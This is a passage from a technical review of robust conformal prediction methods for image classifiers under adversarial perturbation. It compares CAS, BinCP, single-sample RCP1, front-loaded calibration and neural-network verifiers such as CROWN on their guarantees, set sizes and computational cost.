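2. Split the range from 0 to 1 into bins with edges b_1 = 0 < b_2 < … < b_m = 1. For each label, let T_j be the share of copies that score above b_j.
3. Lower every T_j by a margin h to allow for sampling error.
4. Lower each share again, to the smallest value it could have at any input within the radius. This is Φ(Φ⁻¹(T_j − h) − r/σ).
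5. Add up the results to get the conservative score:

s̲ = Σ (b_{j+1} − b_j) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(T_{j+1} − h) − r/σ), for j from 1 to m − 1.

Step 4 applies the worst-case argument behind RSCP to each bin edge b_j separately. It can do so because whether a copy scores above b_j is a function with values 0 and 1. Step 5 works because the average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of T. Taking the share at the upper edge of each bin underestimates that area by at most one bin width. Zargarbashi and colleagues take the formula from work by Kumar and colleagues on certifying a classifier's confidence.

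The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sampled distribution can stray from the true one:

h = √( ln(2/β) / (2 n_mc) ).

This margin holds at all bin edges at once, except with probability β. It is the same as the Hoeffding margin that RSCP+ needs for a single average, apart from the 2 inside the logarithm. Bounding the whole distribution therefore takes only slightly more copies than bounding its mean, and adding bins doesn't increase the number of copies needed.

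With the exact distribution, the CAS bound is always at least as tight as the bound from the mean. With finitely many bins and a margin, it can be looser, though the CAS paper reports that it is tighter in practice. The paper's main comparison omits the sampling correction for both methods because the original RSCP had none. With 10,000 copies, the RSCP sets were larger at every radius. At large radii they were two or three times as large, especially on ImageNet and a graph dataset.

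### Why CAS works better when corrected at calibration

The margin h is the same size everywhere, which is most harmful when the scores cluster at one end of the range. If a label is clearly wrong, every noisy copy gives it a score near 1. With 10,000 copies and β = 0.0005, h is 0.020, so CAS treats 2 per cent of the copies as if they scored 0. This has little effect at r/σ = 0.5, but at r/σ = 2 the conservative score drops to 0.52, and the label enters the dog picture's set.

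Test-time correction applies this bound to every label, and most labels are clearly wrong. Calibration-time correction applies it only to the true labels of the calibration examples, whose scores are more spread out. For new inputs, it then uses only the sampled averages, lowered by an empirical Bernstein margin, which is small when the scores barely vary. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that calibration-time correction made the CAS sets smaller and left the RSCP sets about the same size, and they recommend it as the default.

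All the calibration bounds have to hold at once, which was the objection to putting error bars on calibration scores in RSCP. CAS addresses this by making each bound very reliable. The user chooses a total error probability η, and CAS divides half of it among the calibration examples and half among the labels of the new input, then computes the threshold at level 1 − α + η. This widens the margin h only slightly, because h depends on each bound's error probability β only through a logarithm. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 copies, going from 150 calibration examples to 4,500 widens the margin from 0.023 to 0.027.

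The CAS paper also gives a lower bound on the coverage that ordinary conformal prediction keeps under attack. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in this bound, which compares the calibration scores with a threshold that comes from those same scores. This is a form of overfitting, and they fix it by using a separate evaluation set. The coverage guarantee for the robust sets does not depend on this bound.

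CAS can also protect against an adversary who tampers with the calibration data. The user then finds the safest threshold by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This takes a few minutes per calibration and adds no computation at inference. On CIFAR-10, protecting against two flipped calibration labels raised the average set size from 1.41 to 1.62.

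### The time for a bound, and the published complexity

CAS runs the model only in step 1, and the other steps run once per label on stored scores. The two computation times therefore add, and a single score takes n_mc × t_f + t_b. The entry O(n_mc × t_b) in the complexity table of Massena and colleagues would be right only if CAS computed a new bound for every noisy copy. An appendix of the CAS paper also gives a sum, n_mc × K + K × t_b for all K labels, in which a run of the model counts as a single operation.

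The published timings all use 10,000 copies, so they can't be used to test this, but they do show the size of t_b. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, adding 1,000 bounds raised the time from 0.15 to 2.93 seconds. On 204 calibration images, adding 204 bounds raised it from 0.15 to 0.79 seconds. Both are about 3 milliseconds per bound. Each bound is computed from a closed formula with one term per bin, so a better implementation could probably be faster. For binary data, such as the attributes of a graph's nodes, there is no closed formula, and the time grows with the number of bins times the number of bits the adversary may flip. The reported time is still a few milliseconds at most.

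With ten labels, as in CIFAR-10, the bounds add 30 milliseconds per image. The 10,000 passes take longer than that unless each takes under 3 microseconds, so they take most of the time. With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, the bounds take 3 seconds, as long as 10,000 passes at 0.3 milliseconds each. A small network processed in large batches can be that fast, so the bounds may take half the total time.

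For ten million queries with ten labels each, test-time correction needs 100 million bounds, or about 83 hours of computation at 3 milliseconds per bound. With calibration-time correction, computing the bounds for the 204 images took 0.64 seconds, and this time does not depend on the number of queries.

### BinCP replaces the mean with a quantile

The post-training transformation in RSCP+ pushes most noisy scores close to 0 or 1. BinCP (binarised conformal prediction) makes every score binary. A noisy copy *passes* for a label if its score is at or below a cut-off τ, and BinCP uses only the share of copies that pass.

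The user first fixes a required share p. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use 0.6 for images and report that small changes make no difference. For each calibration example, BinCP then finds the lowest cut-off at which 60 per cent of the noisy copies pass for the true label, which is the 60th percentile of that example's noisy scores. The final τ is the usual conformal threshold computed from these percentiles. For a new, untampered input, the set contains every label for which at least 60 per cent of its noisy copies pass at τ.

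This is ordinary conformal prediction with the 60th percentile of the noisy scores, instead of their mean, as the score, so the standard coverage guarantee applies. The user can also fix τ and calibrate p, which gives the same sets when the noisy scores have a continuous distribution. RSCP and CAS need scores between 0 and 1 to bound an average, but BinCP only checks whether each noisy copy's score passes the threshold τ, so the scores can be on any scale, including the raw outputs of a network.

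### One certificate for every input

Suppose calibration has produced the pair (p, τ). With probability at least 1 − α, a share p or more of the clean input's noisy copies pass for the true label. If an adversary moves the input by at most r, the share can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is the RSCP argument applied to a function that actually takes only the values 0 and 1. The formula depends only on p, r and σ, not on the image, the label or the network, so the user evaluates it once and replaces p with the result in the test for every new input.

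With p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5, the requirement drops from 60 per cent to 40.3 per cent. If the label dog passes on 48 per cent of the tampered picture's copies, fox on 52 per cent and wolf on 3 per cent, the robust set is {dog, fox}. Without the correction, the set would be empty.

It might seem wasteful of accuracy to use one certificate where CAS computes hundreds, but the sets are identical to those from certifying every point. Consider the two alternatives:

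- *Certifying each test label.* Write p̃ for the share that passes at the tampered input. The share at the clean input is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̃) + r/σ), and the label stays if this reaches p. Applying Φ⁻¹, subtracting r/σ and applying Φ turns that condition into p̃ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
- *Certifying each calibration example.* The lower bound rises whenever the share rises, so replacing every share with its bound leaves the examples in the same order. The threshold computed from the bounds is therefore the bound of the original threshold.

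The first argument needs the upward and downward bounds to cancel exactly. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that they do for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and random bit flips. With Gaussian noise, the same certificate also covers perturbations limited in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Some published certificates for other kinds of noise give only a radius within which the prediction stays the same. In their single-sample paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues show how to convert these into bounds on the share, if necessary with a numerical search. In BinCP that search also needs to run only once.

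BinCP's single certificate saves computation relative to CAS, whose bound depends on the full distribution of each label's scores. RSCP doesn't need a separate calculation for every point either, since its correction amounts to adding r/σ to the threshold. Even in CAS, the bounds take under a second in total when the correction is applied at calibration time. The single certificate makes BinCP simpler and compatible with more kinds of noise, but most of the reduction in computation comes from using fewer copies.

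### The binomial correction

The number of copies that pass, out of n_mc, follows a binomial distribution, so BinCP can use the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. Each limit of the interval has an error probability of β = η/(n_cal + K). If k copies pass, the lower limit is the true share at which k or more would pass with probability β, and the upper limit is the share at which k or fewer would pass with probability β. To be conservative, BinCP lowers the required share p to its lower limit before applying the certificate, and raises the share observed at each new input to its upper limit. The threshold again comes from level 1 − α + η.

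The binomial interval is narrow near 0 and 1, where the margin in CAS is too wide. If none of the n copies passes, the upper limit is 1 − β^(1/n). At 10,000 copies and β = 0.0005, this is less than 0.001, compared with the CAS margin of 0.020 for the same clearly wrong label. In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's simulation with normally distributed scores, the binomial interval had a smaller error with 100 copies than the Bernstein margin had with 250. Because one error is in a share and the other is in a mean, the set sizes are better evidence.

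The formulas also show when BinCP has to return every label. The next table gives the share of a label's copies that must pass for the label to enter the set, assuming p = 0.6, 150 calibration examples, ten labels and η = 0.01. "All" means a label enters even if none of its copies pass.

| Copies per input | r/σ = 0.5 | r/σ = 1 | r/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | all | all | all |
| 64 | 3% | all | all |
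| 150 | 13% | 3% | all |
| 500 | 24% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 32% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 20% | 2.9% |
| no sampling error | 40% | 23% | 4.0% |

At r/σ = 0.5, sets become trivial somewhere between 64 and 32 copies. They will already be large at 64, because two passes are enough to admit a label. At r/σ = 1, 64 copies are too few to exclude any label, and at r/σ = 2, 150 are too few. The published results agree with this calculation where they can be compared. It predicts trivial sets for 2,000 copies at r/σ = 3, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report sets containing all ten labels for σ = 0.25 and r = 0.75. The method would need about 4,000 copies at that ratio to exclude any label.

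### From 10,000 copies to 150

The fall from about 10,000 copies to 150 on CIFAR-10 overstates the saving, because 10,000 was more than CAS needed. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that CAS sets on CIFAR-10 grow sharply only below about 2,000 copies, and elsewhere they give the reduction as 2,000 to 150, which is 13-fold. At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, the earlier H100 estimate for a CIFAR-10 pipeline, an image takes 11 seconds with 10,000 copies, 2.2 seconds with 2,000 and 0.17 seconds with 150. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski still describe 150 passes as computationally intensive.

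The trivial sets from Massena and colleagues' 64-copy run therefore show that CAS cannot work on a small budget, but they are not evidence about its sets on a normal one.

BinCP gives smaller sets than CAS with the same number of copies. The next table shows average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 copies and the score 1 − f(x)_y. The experiments used 100 to 250 calibration examples and networks trained at the same noise level σ. Both methods include their sampling corrections.

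| σ | r | CAS, 90% coverage | BinCP, 90% | CAS, 95% coverage | BinCP, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.84 | 1.67 | 6.73 | 2.39 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 7.08 | 2.37 | 10 | 3.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 9.29 | 5.32 |

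At 90 per cent coverage and small radii, BinCP's average set is only about a tenth smaller than CAS's. The difference becomes large when r is about twice σ or when the target is 95 per cent, because CAS then returns almost every label. These sizes are for 2,000 copies, and BinCP's sets must be larger with 150. At r/σ = 0.5, for example, a label needs only 13 per cent of its copies to pass with 150 copies, compared with 32 per cent with 2,000.

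On ImageNet with 2,000 copies and a 90 per cent target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels, so the methods were compared at 85 per cent instead. Without the sampling corrections, the two methods gave similar sets, so BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes almost entirely from its smaller allowance for sampling error rather than from a better worst-case bound. Similarly, CAS without a correction gave only slightly larger sets on CIFAR-10 when the number of copies fell to about ten. A few copies are enough to estimate the scores fairly well, and the thousands of others are used to prove that the estimate is safe.

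Zargarbashi and Bojchevski suggest that CAS fails on ImageNet because it divides its error probability, β, among 1,000 labels. This can only be part of the reason, because the margins depend on β through a logarithm. The division also looks avoidable in both CAS and BinCP. Coverage depends only on the true label, and the noise is independent of which label that is, so it should be enough to account for the error probability of one label, as RSCP+ does. For BinCP with 150 calibration examples and 1,000 labels, this would narrow the intervals by about 11 per cent.

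The comparison with RSCP+ is less clear. BinCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+ with the post-training transformation when both had about 380 labelled examples, 200 of them for fitting the transformation. But Yan and colleagues used more than ten times as much labelled data, and their sets averaged 1.87 labels with 2,048 copies at r = 0.125, slightly below BinCP's 1.95 with 2,000 copies at r = 0.12. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that BinCP's advantage is greatest for users with few labelled examples. Combining the two methods by using the transformed score inside BinCP made the sets slightly smaller at large radii.

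BinCP still needs a network trained on noisy images. With a network trained at σ = 0.12 and run on images with noise of σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels even at r = 0.06, and BinCP returned 4.9. When the network was also trained at σ = 0.25, BinCP returned 1.84. The sets grow less when the noise is lower than in training. With a network trained at σ = 0.25 and run at σ = 0.12, BinCP returned 2.40 labels at r = 0.12, compared with 1.95 when the same network was run at σ = 0.25.

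## One noisy pass per input, and moving the sampling to calibration

BinCP uses most of its noisy copies to prove that an estimated share is safe. RCP1 (robust conformal prediction with one sample) makes no such estimate, so it doesn't need those copies. It runs the model on a single noisy copy of each input, at both calibration and inference, and applies the whole robustness correction to the coverage level. Zargarbashi and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. RCP1 needs more labelled examples at large radii, however, and its prediction sets vary from run to run. Front-Loaded RCP, a 2026 method, samples heavily again, but only at calibration.

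### The procedure

RCP1 differs from ordinary conformal prediction in the noise and in the level at which the user reads off the threshold.

1. Add one random noise vector to each calibration example, run the model on the result, and record the score of the true label.
2. Raise the coverage level from 1 − α to 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).
3. Take the threshold q from the recorded scores at this higher level.
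4. Add one fresh noise vector to each new input, run the model once, and keep every label with a score of at most q.

For 90 per cent coverage, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282. With r/σ = 0.5 this becomes 1.782, and applying Φ gives a nominal level of 0.963. With 205 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 186th smallest score to the 199th. (Anyone copying the pseudocode in the single-sample paper should note that its quantile line has α where the preceding step requires α′. Taken literally, it makes no correction at all.)

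In the cost formula, c_cal and c_test are both t_f, as in ordinary conformal prediction. The radius appears only in step 2, so changing it only requires reading another rank from the same sorted scores. The scores can be on any scale. The model must still handle noisy inputs, so it needs either training on noisy images or a denoising step before classification.

### Why one copy is enough

RSCP, CAS and BinCP each bound a property of one input's noisy scores, such as their mean or a percentile, which the user must estimate from many noisy copies of that input. RCP1 instead bounds the probability that the whole procedure returns a set containing the true label. Conformal prediction already guarantees a value for this probability on clean inputs, so the user does not need to estimate it.

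The proof in Zargarbashi and colleagues has four steps:

1. Every example gets noise from the same distribution, independently of the others, so the noisy examples are still exchangeable. The true label of a clean new input therefore passes the threshold with probability at least 1 − α′.
2. Now fix the calibration set, its noise and the new input, so that only the last noise vector is random. Let β be the probability that the true label passes. It may be close to 1 for an easy image and close to 0 for a hard one, but by the first step its average is at least 1 − α′.
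3. Whether the label passes on a noisy copy is a function with values 0 and 1, so the certificate that BinCP uses applies to it. If the adversary moves the input by at most r, the probability falls no lower than g(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).
4. The function g is increasing and convex (its curve bends upwards). The average of g(β) is then at least g of the average β, which is at least g(1 − α′) = 1 − α.

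Suppose that at some threshold, half the inputs have β = 1 and the other half have β = 0.8, so that average coverage is 90 per cent. With r/σ = 0.5, an attack leaves the first half at 1 and can reduce the second half to 0.634, for an average of 81.7 per cent. Applying g to the overall average gives 78.3 per cent, which is lower and therefore a safe bound. If g were concave, the bound could exceed the true average and the proof would fail.

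For Gaussian noise, g is convex because its slope, exp(tΦ⁻¹(β) − t²/2) with t = r/σ, increases with β. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove convexity for other kinds of noise too, by writing the worst-case bound as the maximum of a family of straight lines, which is always convex.

Their further statement that the guarantee holds on clean inputs for any fixed set of noise vectors isn't true in general. With a fixed set, the new input might get an unusually harmful vector, and its score would then not be comparable with the others. The main result doesn't depend on this claim, since it only requires the noise to be random.

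The argument does not depend on labels, so it also works for regression and for *conformal risk control*, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing a label. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested risk control on street scenes, where the task was to mark every region that might contain a car or a pedestrian while missing at most 15 per cent of the relevant pixels on average. For r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, the user has to calibrate to a limit of about 10 per cent. The marked area grew from 8.3 to 11.0 per cent of the image for cars and from 18.9 to 25.2 per cent for pedestrians, again with one noisy pass per image.

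### Labelled data in place of passes

A high nominal level requires a large calibration set. The formula uses the ⌈(n_cal + 1)(1 − α′)⌉-th smallest score, which exists only if n_cal is at least 1/α′ − 1. With fewer calibration examples, every prediction set contains all the labels. The dog example has nine calibration examples and an 80 per cent target. There, r/σ = 0.5 raises the nominal level to 91 per cent, which requires at least eleven examples, so RCP1 would return all the labels.

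The minimum grows very quickly with the radius:

| r/σ | Nominal level for 90% coverage | Calibration examples needed, 90% | Calibration examples needed, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 26 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 88 | 244 |
| 1.5 | 0.9973 | 369 | about 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | about 1,940 | about 7,500 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | about 108,000 | about 590,000 |

This accounts for the trivial sets in the published CIFAR-10 results. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrated on a tenth of 2,048 images, or about 205. For a 90 per cent target, their sets contained all ten labels at r = 0.37 with σ = 0.25 and at r = 0.75 with σ = 0.5. In both cases r/σ is close to 1.5, and 205 calibration examples are too few for that ratio. At r = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, lowering the target to 85 per cent reduces the minimum number of examples to 178, and the sets averaged 6.3 labels. At r = 0.5 and the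 same σ, raising the target to 95 per cent increases the minimum to 244, and the sets again contained all ten labels.

On ImageNet, every prediction set contained all 1,000 labels at r/σ = 2, even though a tenth of the 50,000 images would be 5,000, which is enough calibration data for that ratio. The calibration sets were probably smaller than 5,000. Coverage at the smallest radius had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points over the 100 random splits, which is about what 1,000 calibration images would produce. With 5,000, it would be about 0.4 points.

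Zargarbashi and colleagues remark that the size of the calibration set does not affect performance. This is reasonable at small radii but fails at large ones, as the table shows. Even when the calibration set is above the minimum size, the threshold may depend on one or two extreme scores. With 205 examples and r/σ = 1, the threshold is the second largest score. At σ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the average prediction set size between splits was 0.80 labels at r = 0.25, compared with 0.24 at r = 0.06.

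A user with 200 labelled images who needs r/σ = 1.5 is better off with BinCP. With 150 copies per image, at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.37, BinCP's prediction sets averaged about 3.9 labels, while RCP1's contained all ten. Labelling another 169 images would give RCP1 a threshold, though at first it would be just the largest score in the calibration set. For a busy service, labelling those images may still cost less than running 149 extra passes on every query.

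For perturbations limited in the ℓ1 norm, using Laplace noise can also reduce the number of examples needed. Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and moving the input by r multiplies a small miss probability by at most exp(√2 r/σ). At r/σ = 2 and 90 per cent coverage, this gives α′ = 0.0059, so 169 examples are enough, compared with 1,940 for Gaussian noise. However, the ℓ1 guarantee is weaker than an ℓ2 guarantee with the same radius, and the model would have to classify well under Laplace noise.

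### How many BinCP copies match it

Zargarbashi and colleagues ran BinCP with different numbers of copies on the same CIFAR-10 networks and recorded how its average set size differed from RCP1's. The next table covers the range of copy numbers over which BinCP's sets become as small as RCP1's, for a 90 per cent target. The last column is the RCP1 size plus the reported difference.

| σ | r | RCP1, 1 copy | Copies at which BinCP matches it | BinCP, 200 copies |
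|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.16 | 150–200 | 2.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.65 | 100–150 | 2.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 3.32 | 70–80 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.18 | about 70 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.68 | more than 200 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.94 | more than 200 | 3.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.74 | 150–200 | 3.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.50 | 100–150 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.30 | 90–100 | 4.44 |

The single-sample paper reports that BinCP needs 70 to 110 copies to match RCP1, but the range is wider. RCP1 compares best when r is small relative to σ, because the nominal level then hardly rises while BinCP still has to allow for sampling error. As r grows, BinCP needs fewer copies to outperform RCP1, though it still needs enough to avoid trivial sets. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, BinCP returned all ten labels with 60 copies and matched RCP1 with 70.

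BinCP gives smaller sets than RCP1 when it has enough computation. In the earlier comparison at σ = 0.25, BinCP with 2,000 copies gave an average of 1.95 labels at r = 0.12 and 2.39 at r = 0.25. RCP1's single pass gives about 0.7 and 1.8 more labels, respectively. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer RCP1 for users who cannot run many passes. RCP1 also lets these users run a larger and more accurate model, which may reduce the difference in set size.

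On ImageNet, they put the match at 64 to 128 copies per image. With σ = 0.5, RCP1's sets averaged 14 labels at r = 0.06, 34 at r = 0.25 and 98 at r = 0.5. Averages can mislead with a thousand classes, because a few very large sets dominate them. The share of sets with at most ten labels was 63 per cent at r = 0.06, 43 per cent at r = 0.25 and 25 per cent at r = 0.5.

### Sets that depend on the draw

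Two runs of RCP1 on the same image use different noise and may return different sets. Every smoothing method has some of this randomness, but averaging over many noisy copies reduces it. When Zargarbashi and colleagues repeatedly redrew the noise for CIFAR-10 images, the set sizes for a given image varied considerably more with RCP1 than with BinCP using 150 copies.

Coverage and average set size don't measure this variation. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* shows the same problem with a different method, which keeps the promised coverage but gives the same patient a different interval on each query. A doctor could hardly use such a tool, however good its averages. RCP1 doesn't randomise to make its sets look smaller, but a user who reruns it can also get a different set for the same input.

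Repeating the run and keeping the labels that appear in more than half of the sets can weaken the guarantee. If each run misses the true label with probability at most 10 per cent, the combined set can miss it with probability up to 20 per cent, because at least half the runs can miss it together. Keeping every label that appears in any run preserves the 10 per cent limit but makes the sets larger.

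RCP1's robust guarantee is also averaged over the noise, along with the inputs and calibration sets. The prediction set for a tampered input contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α on average, but the probability may be much lower for a particular image. By contrast, with verification or an exactly known smoothed score, any label in the ordinary set for the clean input is certain to be in the robust set for any tampered version.

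The average applies only if the adversary chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise. An adversary who knows the next noise vector can attack the resulting noisy image as if there were no smoothing. In their later paper on proxy certificates, Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a suitable threat model for single-sample inference. The adversary may know the model's weights and the clean input, but the defender draws new noise for every query after the adversary has chosen the perturbation.

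This rules out fixing the random seed to make the sets repeatable. Even if the seed stayed secret, an adversary who could query the system beforehand could try many perturbations and submit one that had already made the set miss the true label. The sampling corrections in RSCP+, CAS and BinCP also assume noise that is independent of the perturbation, so a known seed undermines their proofs. Against these methods, however, the adversary has to mislead the model on a large share of the noisy copies at once, which is presumably much harder.

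### Moving the sampling to calibration

RCP1 saves passes at both calibration and inference, although calibration happens only once. *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction* (ICML 2026) proposes using many noisy copies per example at calibration and one or very few at inference. It reports considerably smaller prediction sets at larger radii, with the same computational complexity as the state of the art when test inputs far outnumber calibration examples. With a few copies at inference, the method also gives nearly deterministic sets of consistent size while keeping the robustness guarantee. Like RCP1, it treats the model as a black box.

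Extra noisy copies at calibration can help even when inference uses only one, because they give information about how β varies between inputs. The last step of the RCP1 proof applies g to the average β, which gives a tight bound only if every input has the same β, and real inputs differ. Suppose the true label always passes for 80 per cent of inputs, and for the other 20 per cent it passes on only some of the noisy copies. If we know this, robust coverage of 90 per cent at r/σ = 0.5 requires only that the harder inputs stay at 50 per cent after an attack. They then need 69.1 per cent before it, which makes average clean coverage 93.8 per cent. RCP1 uses only the average β, so it needs clean coverage of 96.3 per cent. At r/σ = 2, the required clean coverage is 99.5 per cent with this information and 99.95 per cent for RCP1, which therefore allows only about a ninth as many misses.

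Collecting more labelled data does not remove this difference, because one noisy score per example doesn't show how often that example would pass. Scoring many noisy copies of the same example does show this, and the paper on proxy certificates contains a calibration rule that uses the information. Front-Loaded RCP may use a different rule, but this one shows what the extra passes can do. It applies to any loss that is either 0 or 1, such as a missed label.

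For each calibration example i and candidate threshold q, the user counts the noisy copies whose true label scores above q. An exact binomial interval turns the count into an upper limit u_i(q) on the miss probability, with an error probability of δ/n_cal. The rule then selects the smallest q for which

(1 + Σ Φ(Φ⁻¹(u_i(q)) + r/σ)) / (n_cal + 1) ≤ α − δ,

where the sum runs over the calibration examples. Each term is the worst miss probability that an adversary could cause for that example. A new input needs one noisy pass, and the user compares its scores with q.

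This rule reintroduces sampling error, but only at calibration. With 205 examples, r/σ = 1.5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the terms in the sum may average at most 0.086. Even if an example passes on all of 1,000 copies, its term is 0.20, so no useful threshold exists. With 10,000 copies the term is 0.056, which leaves room for some misses. Calibration would then take about two million passes, and might give useful sets where RCP1, with the same labelled data, returns every label. At large radii, it is therefore sensible to compare the cost of these passes with the cost of labelling more examples. In the proxy-certificate setting, Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise report that more sampling at calibration can increase the share of inputs they certify, while still using one sample per test input.

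### When heavy calibration pays

With m_cal copies per calibration example and m_test per new input, the number of passes is

n_cal × m_cal + n_test × m_test.

BinCP with m copies at both stages takes (n_cal + n_test) × m. If m_test is smaller than m, the front-loaded arrangement takes fewer passes once

n_test > n_cal × (m_cal − m) / (m − m_test).

With 1,000 calibration examples, the single-pass method runs 2,000,000 passes at calibration if it uses 2,000 noisy copies of each example, and then one pass per test input. If BinCP uses 150 copies of every calibration and test input, the single-pass method needs fewer passes in total after about 12,400 test inputs. Using five copies per test input to make the prediction sets steadier raises that number to about 12,800. These figures count only passes, and the two methods may return sets of different sizes.

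Heavy calibration always takes more passes than RCP1, so it is worthwhile only if it produces smaller prediction sets. The two million calibration passes in this example add an average of 400 passes per image on a benchmark with 5,000 test images, 20 per query for a service that answers 100,000 queries, and 0.2 per query for one that answers ten million. The n_test to use is the number of queries between recalibrations, so for a team that replaces its model every week, the average is two million divided by the number of queries in a week.

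For a large service, the number of copies at inference matters more. Ten million queries take ten million passes with one copy each and fifty million with five, so the steadier sets take twenty times as many passes as the whole calibration. At small radii, RCP1 with one copy at both stages is hard to improve on, because the nominal level barely rises and heavier calibration can recover little. The case for heavy calibration is strongest when r/σ is large, labelled examples are few and queries are many.

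## Verification-based methods: VRCP-I and VRCP-C

A neural-network *verifier* uses the model's weights to bound how far the output can move when the input moves by at most r. Jeary and colleagues build prediction sets from these bounds in two ways. VRCP-I (verifiably robust conformal prediction via robust inference) runs the verifier on every new input, and VRCP-C (via robust calibration) runs it on every calibration example. Neither method adds noise as smoothing does, so there is no sampling error to allow for. The computing time depends on t_v, the time for one verifier run, which can range from the time of two forward passes to several hours.

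### What a verifier computes

For a given input, a verifier returns lower and upper bounds on each of the network's outputs that hold for every input within the radius. An attack cannot supply such bounds, because it can miss a perturbation that changes the prediction. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of an eight that a small network still classified correctly after a gradient attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify the picture as a two.

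A *complete* verifier finds the exact minimum and maximum. Most image networks use ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the network is linear and its extremes are easy to compute. A complete verifier therefore splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. If k neurons could be on or off, there may be 2^k cases. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case is unlikely to exist. They say Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can take several hours on one example for a network with only 300 neurons.

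An *incomplete* verifier returns valid limits that may be wider than necessary, but it is much faster than a complete one. Its limits are good enough for robust conformal prediction, though wider limits make the prediction sets larger.

### Interval propagation and CROWN on two neurons

Consider a toy network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x + 0.6)
- h₂ = max(0, x + 0.2)
- output o = h₁ − h₂

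The labels are dog and fox, and the probability of dog is 1/(1 + e^(−o)). The input is x = 0 and the radius is 1, so tampering can move x anywhere from −1 to 1. Without tampering, o is 0.4, so dog's score is 0.40 and fox's is 0.60.

*Interval bound propagation* carries a range through each layer. The value x + 0.6 lies between −0.4 and 1.6, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.6, and h₂ similarly lies between 0 and 1.2. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives a lower bound of −1.2 on h₁ − h₂, and subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives an upper bound of 1.6. These bounds are loose because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x, and no single x makes one of them smallest and the other largest.

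*CROWN*, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. The lower line passes through the ReLU's corner with slope 1 if u is at least |l|, and slope 0 otherwise. In the example this gives

- x + 0.6 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.8(x + 1)
- x + 0.2 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.6(x + 1).

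Subtracting the upper line of h₂ from the lower line of h₁ gives o ≥ 0.4x, so o is at least −0.4. Subtracting the lower line of h₂ from the upper line of h₁ gives o ≤ 0.6 − 0.2x, so o is at most 0.8.

The lower line may in fact have any slope between 0 and 1. *α-CROWN* searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. With a slope of 0.6 for h₁ and 0.8 for h₂, the terms in x cancel, and o lies between −0.24 and 0.64. (Jeary and colleagues describe α-CROWN as a branch-and-bound method. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, attribute the case-splitting to its extension β-CROWN.)

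| Method | Limits on o | Lowest possible dog score | Lowest possible fox score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1.2 to 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CROWN | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| α-CROWN | −0.24 to 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Exact | 0 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.42, fox enters the prediction set under interval propagation and CROWN, but α-CROWN keeps it out.

With many inputs, CROWN ends with a linear function of the whole image. A perturbation of size r can change this function by at most r times a norm of its coefficients: their Euclidean length for ℓ2, the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞, and the largest absolute value for ℓ1. One verifier can therefore handle all three norms.

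### Cost in layers and neurons

In a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons each, a forward pass multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix at every layer, which takes about mn² multiplications. According to Gowal and colleagues, interval propagation takes as much computation as two forward passes, because each layer needs one matrix-vector product for the centre of the range and one for its width.

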